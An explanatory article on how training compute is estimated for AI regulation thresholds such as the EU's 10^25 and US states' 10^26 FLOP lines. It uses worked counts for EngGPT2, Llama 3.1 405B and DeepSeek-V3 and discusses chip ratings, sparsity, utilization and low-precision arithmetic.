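# How training compute is counted for AI regulation, and where the count is disputed

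## What a compute threshold is and how training compute is estimated

A compute threshold is a fixed number of arithmetic operations that a law uses to decide which AI models need oversight. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to make it. If that total exceeds the threshold, the developer has duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

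According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, the first working compute threshold came with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the EU adopted its own in June 2024. The article also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Developers and outsiders usually estimate the total with one of two formulas. Both are simple, and most of the disputes are about the numbers that go into them.

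### Operations and operations per second

FLOP stands for floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in floating-point form, a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. The law journal article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

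Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 as an example, a common data-center chip with a peak rating of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

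People who write about these laws sometimes confuse the two units. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, spells out the "FLOPs" in the thresholds as floating-point operations per second, although the thresholds are totals. The mistake is easy to make, partly because Executive Order 14110 used both units. Besides its threshold for models, it had a reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, as Heim and Koessler point out.

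### Counting from the model's design

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. During training, the model first makes a forward pass over the text, predicting each next token. In the backward pass that follows, the software calculates how to change each parameter to make those predictions slightly better.

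Nearly all of the forward pass is matrix multiplication. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication (its value times an input) and one addition (the product joins a running sum). A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass has two jobs of about that size. One is to find how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, so that the correction can travel down to the layer below, and the other is to find how the error depends on the parameters themselves. That makes 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over the whole run:

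**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this approximation to relate a model's performance to its size and training. Generating text requires no backward pass, so it takes only about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train on the same token.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the other tokens in its context, which grows with the context's length. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have to do this work. The 2020 paper gives the compute for the forward pass as 2N plus 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the size of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. For a standard transformer, the ratio of the extra term to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the width. With a width of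 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens, that is 8%, so dropping the term changes the estimate little. With the same width and a context of 32,768 tokens, it is 67%. The paper dropped the term because its models were wide and their contexts short, which is not always the case in long-context training.

The estimate also depends on two counting conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large public database of models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match chip makers' ratings. Some sources count it as one, which halves the total. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Epoch AI includes only the active parameters in the formula.

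### Counting from the hardware

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

**training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rating × utilization**

A chip's peak rating is the highest speed its maker states. Utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the shortfall to memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead, which leave chips waiting for data part of the time.

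Utilization is the least certain input, because developers often don't publish it. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI said only that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilization of 0.3. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Because this method relies on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design whenever it has enough detail.

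The figure that developers usually report, model FLOP utilization, is the number of tokens processed per second multiplied by the FLOP each token should need, divided by the hardware's peak rating. Because the FLOP per token is calculated from the model's design, a hardware-based count that uses model FLOP utilization partly repeats the architecture-based count. Close agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

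### One model counted both ways

EngGPT2, an Italian model from the company Engineering Group, is a convenient case because its developers published the inputs to both formulas. It has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token, and it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The architecture-based count is:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP

For the hardware-based count, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report about 235,000 A100 hours of pre-training, the long first stage of training. That is 8.46 × 10^8 chip-seconds. They take the peak as 312 trillion FLOP/s and put average utilization at 21%:

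(8.46 × 10^8) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.21 = 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The second figure is 23% higher. Rounding explains part of the gap. The developers elsewhere give the active share as 20.27% of the parameters, or about 3.2 billion, which raises the first count to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Including the context term, which the short formula omits, would raise it further. The later stages of training add about 3%, and the developers put the total for all stages at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

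An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would get a less accurate estimate, because this run was less efficient than most. Epoch AI's usual utilization range of 30–50% would put pre-training between 7.9 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23. Someone who put all 16 billion parameters into the first formula would get 2.4 × 10^23. Either mistake can put the estimate above 10^23, the lowest threshold in the EU's rules.

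### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 (indicative) | Treatment as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | In use; duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification, evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reports | In force; full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
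| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export controls | Rescinded |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

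The EU's lower threshold, 10^23, comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. It is a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can exceed it without being general enough to qualify as a general-purpose model, or fall below it and still qualify. EngGPT2's developers, for example, classify it as a general-purpose model although their compute total for it is below 10^23. The Commission had first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The higher threshold, 10^25, is set in the Act itself. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider whose model meets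 it must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, and may estimate the compute from either the hardware used or the model's architecture.

The US executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold is no longer in force, but state laws now use the same figure. California's law adopted it and puts its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to follow California's closely, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Illinois followed in July with the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's main addition is a required audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other two states requires.

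### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators care about risk, but nobody can measure the risk of a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute instead. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to book the chips and find the money. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is still under way. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is a model to test, and user numbers are not available until the model is public.

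Compute also correlates with capability, at least loosely. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a regular way. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. A developer that used less compute to stay below the threshold would get a weaker model if it used the same methods. Compute also correlates with cost, so the rules mostly don't affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, using what they call an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100.

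Finally, they argue that others can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can report that without seeing the model or its data. This makes chip-hours checkable, but converting them to FLOP also requires a utilization figure. For EngGPT2, the usual assumption about utilization was enough to make it unclear which side of a threshold the model was on. Under the EU's rules, the model's provider makes the estimate and keeps records of how it did so.

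### The objection that the proxy is unstable

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Better data and training methods keep improving the performance achievable with a given amount of compute. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best entries with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, now outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

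These comparisons are by parameter count, but the formula for training compute also includes the number of training tokens. Llama-3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, much more than its parameter count would suggest. The leaderboard therefore makes capability look less dependent on compute than it is. It still supports the narrower claim that increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold over time.

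Hooker also argues that scaling laws predict a model's error on held-out text, while regulators worry about specific abilities, which often appear irregularly as models grow. She points out that a developer can make a finished model stronger without more training, for instance by letting it reason at length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Work that Hooker cites puts the gain from some of these techniques at 5 to 20 times, but a count of training operations doesn't include the computation they use. She adds that no government has explained why it picked 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

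Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and cite the same range of 5 to 20 times for improvements made after pre-training. But they argue that the threshold should serve as a first filter that identifies models for notification and testing, with the test results determining which safeguards the developer needs. A harmless model that crossed the threshold would require some paperwork and an evaluation, after which the regulator could reduce its oversight. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would leave time to adjust.

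I think the reply works well for harmless models above the threshold but much less well for dangerous models below it, because the filter misses them.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. According to CSIS, California's legislators considered a weaker version of this power but dropped it. Ansari (2026) addresses effort spent after training in *Beyond Training*, and finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach all attach duties to training rather than use. He still considers thresholds a useful initial filter, as do Heim and Koessler.

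Hooker proposes a moving threshold that would select the top 5–10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, whereas the number above a fixed threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. However, a moving threshold would make it harder for developers to predict whether a model will be regulated. A developer planning a training run can work out whether it will pass 10^25 FLOP, but cannot know how the model will rank against those that competitors have not finished yet.

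### When a counting choice matters

Heim and Koessler say that the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute behind the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two equals about six months of growth. Their view is reasonable for a regulator deciding roughly where to set a threshold. But for a developer whose model is close to the threshold, the method of measurement can determine whether the duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the general difficulty that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

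Whether a counting choice matters depends on how far the total is from the threshold. EngGPT2, at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 175 times below the EU's 10^25 threshold, so even multiplying its total by ten would leave it without systemic-risk duties. But it is only 1.75 times below the 10^23 threshold, so doubling its total would put it over.

Apertus, an open model trained at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, is in the same position at the higher threshold. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher, and both figures are below the threshold. A counting convention that doubled the developers' figure would give 1.35 × 10^25, and the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

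The uncertainty in outsiders' estimates is often much larger than a factor of two. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three, and "likely" if it is probably within a factor of ten, which is the gap between the EU's upper threshold and the American one. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, and another 126 that were possibly above it.

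## Llama 3.1 405B: chip ratings, sparsity and utilization

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta published enough about its training for anyone to count the operations from either the model's design or the hardware, and the two counts agree fairly well. But Nvidia gives two peak ratings for the chip Meta used, the H100: a dense rating for ordinary matrices, and a sparse rating, twice as high, for matrices in which half the values are zero. Someone who multiplies the chip-hours by the sparse rating and leaves out utilization gets almost six times Meta's total.

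### Four counts of one training run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. The model is not a mixture of experts, so every parameter counts for every token. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports.

Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, to train the 405B model, according to its model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* page reproduces. The card's total of 39.3 million hours includes two smaller models, so using it would raise every hardware-based result by 27%. Meta trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which the H100's dense rating is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Meta reports utilization of 38–43%.

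| Method | Calculation | Total, in FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Hardware-based, 40% utilization | (1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Dense rating, no utilization | (1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Sparse rating, no utilization | (1.11 × 10^11) × (1.979 × 10^15) | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

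All four totals are above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the choice makes no difference there. It does at 10^26, the American threshold.

The first two rows estimate how many operations the run used. The third row is a ceiling, the most 16-bit operations the chips could have done in the training time. To reach the 10^26 threshold, the run would have needed 91% utilization, about twice what Meta achieved. A cloud company that knows only the chip-hours can still calculate this ceiling, and if it is below the threshold, the company doesn't need to estimate utilization. Llama's ceiling is slightly above the threshold, so an estimate is needed. Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Outsiders often have to use such a range. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives compute growth.

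The hardware-based count is 16% above the architecture-based one, which is within the error margin the European Commission allows. Interruptions probably explain part of the gap, because Meta's utilization figures cover only the time when training was running, whereas the chip-hours may include time when it had stopped. Meta puts effective training time at more than 90%, and subtracting a full 10% would lower the hardware-based count to 4.0 × 10^25. The short formula also omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another. Nvidia's benchmarking recipe for this model uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the short formula gives. At that rate the architecture-based count would be 4.1 × 10^25, so the two corrections together could close the gap.

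A utilization figure is only valid with the chip rating the developer used to calculate it. Meta reports 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip at 41% utilization, which fits a peak of about 989 trillion. Against the sparse rating, the same speed would be 20% utilization. An outsider who applied Meta's roughly 40% utilization to the sparse rating would get 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the correct result and close to the American threshold. Nvidia's recipe also uses 989 trillion to calculate utilization for BF16 training.

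### Structured sparsity

The sparse rating depends on structured sparsity, a feature Nvidia introduced with the A100. Its purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run. If a parameter is zero, its product with any input is zero too, and the chip can skip the multiplication. Zeros scattered at random help very little, because the chip has to find them first. Nvidia therefore requires a fixed pattern, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, explain how it works:

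1. Software sets the two smallest of every four parameters to zero. The group 5, 0.1, −0.2, 3 becomes 5, 0, 0, 3.
2. The software stores only the 5 and the 3, each with a two-bit label for its position. At 16 bits per value, the group takes up 36 bits instead of 64.
3. The chip reads the labels and fetches only the first and fourth inputs, which are the ones it needs.
4. The chip performs two multiplications and two additions. Without the pattern it would have performed four of each.

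The chip can therefore process the matrix in half the time. Nvidia's sparse rating counts all eight operations, although the chip performs only four. Nvidia (2022) labelled the higher numbers "effective" when it announced the H100. With sparsity in use, an H100 still performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and skips an equal number. The chips could therefore have performed at most half of the 2.2 × 10^26 operations in the table's last row in the time available.

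Ordinary training gets no benefit from the sparsity feature because nearly all the parameters are non-zero. The chip does not create the required pattern of zeros, so software has to supply a matrix already in compressed form. Otherwise, the multiplication runs at dense speed. Keeping to the pattern during training is difficult because the parameters change at every step, so the software has to keep choosing which ones to drop. Dropping half of them also disturbs the learning. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by training the model normally, pruning it once, and then repeating the whole training session with the zeros held in place. They accept training twice because the finished model runs faster whenever it is used.

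*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, a paper from Meta (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), tested the pattern in pre-training. It measured a speedup of about 1.5 times for individual multiplications, against 2 in theory, and estimates 1.2 times for a whole run at the 405B scale if the developer applies the pattern to the feed-forward layers, which do much of the model's arithmetic. Applying it to both sets of weights in those layers throughout training also reduced the quality of a model with about 1 billion parameters, raising its training loss from 2.758 to 2.844. The paper's best recipe, which adds another form of sparsity, matched normal training only because it finished with ordinary dense steps. These made up half of all steps for the smaller model and nearly four-fifths for one with 7 billion parameters. A developer that used this recipe would therefore still have no reason to count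 its training at the sparse rating.

Even for running finished models, sparsity often gives a smaller speedup than the chip's rating suggests. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's B200, sparse multiplication of small matrices was sometimes slower than dense multiplication. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) finds that reducing numeric precision is faster and more accurate than adding sparsity, if the chip supports a lower precision.

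### How Nvidia states the two ratings

Nvidia's specification table for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, with an asterisk beside the format's name, and gives no dense figure. The same number is also the chip's dense rating for FP8, an 8-bit format, so anyone who finds it in a filing would have to ask whether it is the sparse BF16 rating or the dense FP8 rating.

For newer chips, Nvidia's practice varies from row to row. The figures below are per chip, in 10^15 FLOP/s. Those for the B200 and B300 are Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip board, divided by eight.

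| Chip | Number format | With sparsity | Dense | What Nvidia lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 1.979 | 0.989 | Sparse |
| B200 | BF16 | 4.5 | 2.25 | Sparse, with a note to halve it |
| B300 | FP4 (4-bit) | 18 | 13.5 | Both |
| Rubin | BF16 | – | 4 | Dense |
| Rubin | FP4 (4-bit) | 50 | 35 | Sparse for inference, dense for training |

Nvidia's HGX page, which covers the eight-chip boards, uses both the sparse and dense conventions. It lists a sparse BF16 figure of 36 × 10^15 for eight B200s and a dense one of 32 × 10^15 for eight of the newer Rubin chips. On a dense basis Rubin is about 1.8 times as fast, but a reader who missed the footnotes would conclude that it is slower.

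Halving the sparse rating doesn't always give the dense one. In 4-bit format, the sparse rating is only a third higher than the dense one for the B300, and 43% higher for Rubin. Nvidia labels Rubin's ratings clearly. On its page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, every rating labelled for training is dense, and the only sparse one is for inference.

### Useful operations and operations performed

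Even with the right chip rating, the count depends on which operations are included. The short formula and model FLOP utilization both count only the operations the model's design requires. The chips usually perform more, for three main reasons.

**Recomputed activations.** The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them takes a great deal of memory. Developers can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them when needed, a technique called activation checkpointing. Recomputing all of them requires another forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, or by a third. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would have brought the total to 5.1 × 10^25 operations. Meta avoided recomputation for sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length it used for most of pre-training. If it recomputed everything in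 the final long-context stage of about 800 billion tokens, that added only a few percent to the total.

**Restarts.** During training, the software regularly saves a copy of the model. When a chip fails, the job may have to go back to the last copy and repeat the work since then. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributes about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Since effective training time was above 90%, repeated work can have added at most about 11% to the training compute. The real figure was probably well below that, because the lost time also includes waiting and restarting, when the chips do little arithmetic.

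**Failed and experimental runs.** No similar limit applies to runs that a developer abandons. A run that stops halfway adds 50%, and a developer can abandon several. Meta describes this model's training as very stable and says it did not have to step in to get the model learning properly again. Meta also trained many small models to choose the size of the large one, but used at most 10^22 FLOP for each. A hundred runs of that size would add less than 3%.

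For Llama 3.1 405B, full recomputation and the largest possible allowance for restarts would together bring the count to 5.6 × 10^25 operations, still well below 10^26. For a model at 7 or 8 × 10^25, the same additions could push it over that threshold. If two developers trained identical models, a rule that counts all operations performed would also require more from the one that had to recompute because its chips had less memory. The argument for counting only useful operations is that the extra ones don't make the finished model more capable.

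### Cluster thresholds

A threshold for a computing cluster has to rely on chip ratings, whereas a threshold for a single model can use a count based on the model's architecture. Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that had networking of over 100 Gbit/s and a "theoretical maximum" capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The order did not specify a number format or mention sparsity.

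The order's wording supports more than one reading. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest number on the data sheet, which for the H100 is the sparse 8-bit rating of 3,958 trillion operations per second. But "for training AI" suggests the dense rating, because ordinary training cannot use the sparse one. The order also defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, so a multiplication that the chip skips arguably does not count. A company would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold on the dense 16-bit rating, about 50,500 on the sparse 16-bit rating, and about 25,300 on the sparse 8-bit rating.

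Meta's cluster shows how much the choice of rating could matter. The company trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips in a cluster of 24,576 H100s. The chips were in one building and connected by 400 Gbit/s links, so the cluster met the order's other conditions. Its capacity was 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s on the dense 16-bit rating, about a quarter of the threshold. On the sparse 8-bit rating it was 9.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and about 700 more chips would have put it over the threshold.

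The ambiguity also affected one of the order's rules about models. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Until the government set other criteria, a model qualified only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. The choice of chip rating could therefore decide whether a training run was reportable even when nobody disputed how many operations it used. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that never became law, used the same speed and networking figures but dropped the requirement of a single data center, as Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The bill would have covered clusters spread over several sites, but it did not settle which rating to use. A cluster rule could remove the ambiguity by specifying the dense rating and a number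 format, or by weighting each operation by its number of bits, as US export controls do.

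## DeepSeek-V3: low-precision arithmetic and partly active models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it mostly with 8-bit numbers, whereas Meta used 16-bit numbers for Llama 3.1. Depending on how someone treats these two features, the count for the same training run ranges from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or from a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold to six times it.

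### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek (2024) reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s, or 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links to other chips than the H100, but the same rated speeds for dense 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Method | Calculation | Total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
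|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| All parameters | 6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 16-bit rating, no utilization | (9.59 × 10^9) × (9.89 × 10^14) | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 8-bit rating, no utilization | (9.59 × 10^9) × (1.979 × 10^15) | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

Most of the model's layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks eight of them, and one more expert processes every token. The others do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so the formula should use only the active parameters. Training updates all the experts over the course of the run, because different tokens go to different experts, but using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations. The chips could have performed only about a third of that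 in the chip-hours used for pre-training, even running at their full 8-bit rating the whole time.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines leave some room for this mistake because they give the short formula with the *total* number of parameters. They offer it only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but a reader who missed the word "dense" would put DeepSeek-V3 far above the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is clearer because it recommends counting only the experts that a token activates.

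Counting all of V3's parameters would not give the number of operations, which the laws require. The figure would also rise whenever a developer added experts, even if the chips did no extra work. One argument for the larger figure is that it may be a better guide to capability. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11.5 times as many operations to train. Counting all parameters would rank V3 above Llama.

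### What fewer bits save and what they lose

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. Each format divides its bits among the three.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | What 2.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 2.4000001 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 2.406 |
| 8-bit (FP8, E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
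| 4-bit (FP4) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The chip delivers a fixed number of bits to its multiplying circuits in each clock cycle, so twice as many numbers arrive when each is half as wide. The chip has room for enough multipliers to process them because a multiplier for narrow numbers takes much less space. Narrow numbers also need less memory and network traffic.

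Using fewer bits reduces precision and range. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the possible values of a 4-bit number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Training involves numbers of very different sizes, so the software divides them into small blocks and rescales each block to fit. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share one 8-bit scale factor, which usually makes the largest 6. Anything smaller than a twenty-fourth of the largest then rounds to zero. Including its share of the scale factor, each "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits.

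Rounding errors do the most harm when they are all in the same direction, because training adds up corrections over many steps. Nvidia therefore rounds the corrections up or down at random. A value of 2.4 becomes 3 four times in ten and 2 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2.4. Nvidia also mixes the numbers within a block before some multiplications, to spread out unusually large ones. The mixing takes a few extra operations that the short formula omits.

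Even in an 8-bit multiply-and-add, only one of the two operations, the multiplication, is 8-bit. The chip adds the product of two 8-bit numbers to a running sum that has more bits. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of that sum, which led to errors of up to nearly 2% in a test, so DeepSeek's software moved the sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

### How much low precision costs in practice

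According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open-source model before V3 had used 8-bit training. DeepSeek used it for the main matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. The attention calculations, the router, the first and last layers, and the master copy of the parameters stayed at 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek tested its low-precision method on two smaller mixture-of-experts models instead of training V3 twice to compare precisions. In both tests, the loss, or prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training, which DeepSeek considers normal variation between runs. But when DeepSeek used larger blocks for some of the corrections in the backward pass, a 16-billion-parameter model stopped learning properly after about 300 billion tokens.

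Training in 4-bit is newer, and the losses are somewhat larger. A 2025 Nvidia paper compares a 4-bit run with an 8-bit run over 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what Nvidia believes is the largest 4-bit run so far. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit methods with 16-bit training.

| Model | Tokens | Comparison | Extra loss |
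|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test model, 16B | 1.33 trillion | 8-bit with 16-bit | Below 0.25% |
| DeepSeek test model, 230B | About 0.9 trillion | 8-bit with 16-bit | Below 0.25% |
| Nvidia, 12B | 10 trillion | 4-bit with 8-bit | Below 1% for most of the run, just above 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron-H, 8B | 1 trillion | 4-bit with 16-bit | Below 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B (3B active) | 1 trillion | 4-bit with 16-bit | Below 0.81% |
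| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B (55B active) | 20 trillion | 4-bit with short 16-bit branches | Below 0.4% on average |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is weaker evidence than the others because Nvidia never trained a 16-bit version from the start. Instead, at three points in the run, it copied the model, continued training the copy in 16-bit for 74 billion tokens, and compared the two. A copy already trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit may not catch up with a model trained in 16-bit throughout.

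The effect on test scores is harder to see. Nvidia's 12B model scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It did worse on coding, scoring 56.67% against 59.52%, though Nvidia suspects the gap may be noise.

None of these models was trained entirely in 4-bit, as the 4-bit runs kept roughly the last 15% of the network at higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8B model in 4-bit, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are a poor guide to long runs. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports another warning sign in a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, the corrections for 7% of the model's parameters were exactly zero. In a smaller model, 4-bit training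 produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training, and the excess disappeared when Nvidia switched back to 16-bit.

### Choosing a chip rating for DeepSeek-V3

A hardware-based count has to use the chip's peak rating for the number format in use. Erben and colleagues advise using the rating for the format in each phase of training. DeepSeek-V3 used several formats within every step, so the right peak is between the 8-bit and 16-bit ratings. If a tenth of the operations ran at 16 bits and the rest at 8, the peak would be about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

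The choice of precision matters because the two ceilings are on opposite sides of 10^25. Including the later training stages, DeepSeek's total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which puts the 16-bit ceiling at 9.93 × 10^24, less than 1% below the threshold. A cloud company that assumed 16-bit training would have concluded that the run could not have crossed the threshold. At 8 bits the ceiling is twice as high, so the company would have needed to estimate utilization to judge whether the run had crossed it.

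Averaged over all the chip-hours, each of DeepSeek's chips performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, a utilization of about 17% of the 8-bit rating or 35% of the 16-bit one. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gives 341 trillion, so DeepSeek's chips were no faster in practice than Meta's, although 8-bit arithmetic is rated twice as fast as 16-bit. One likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens back and forth between chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

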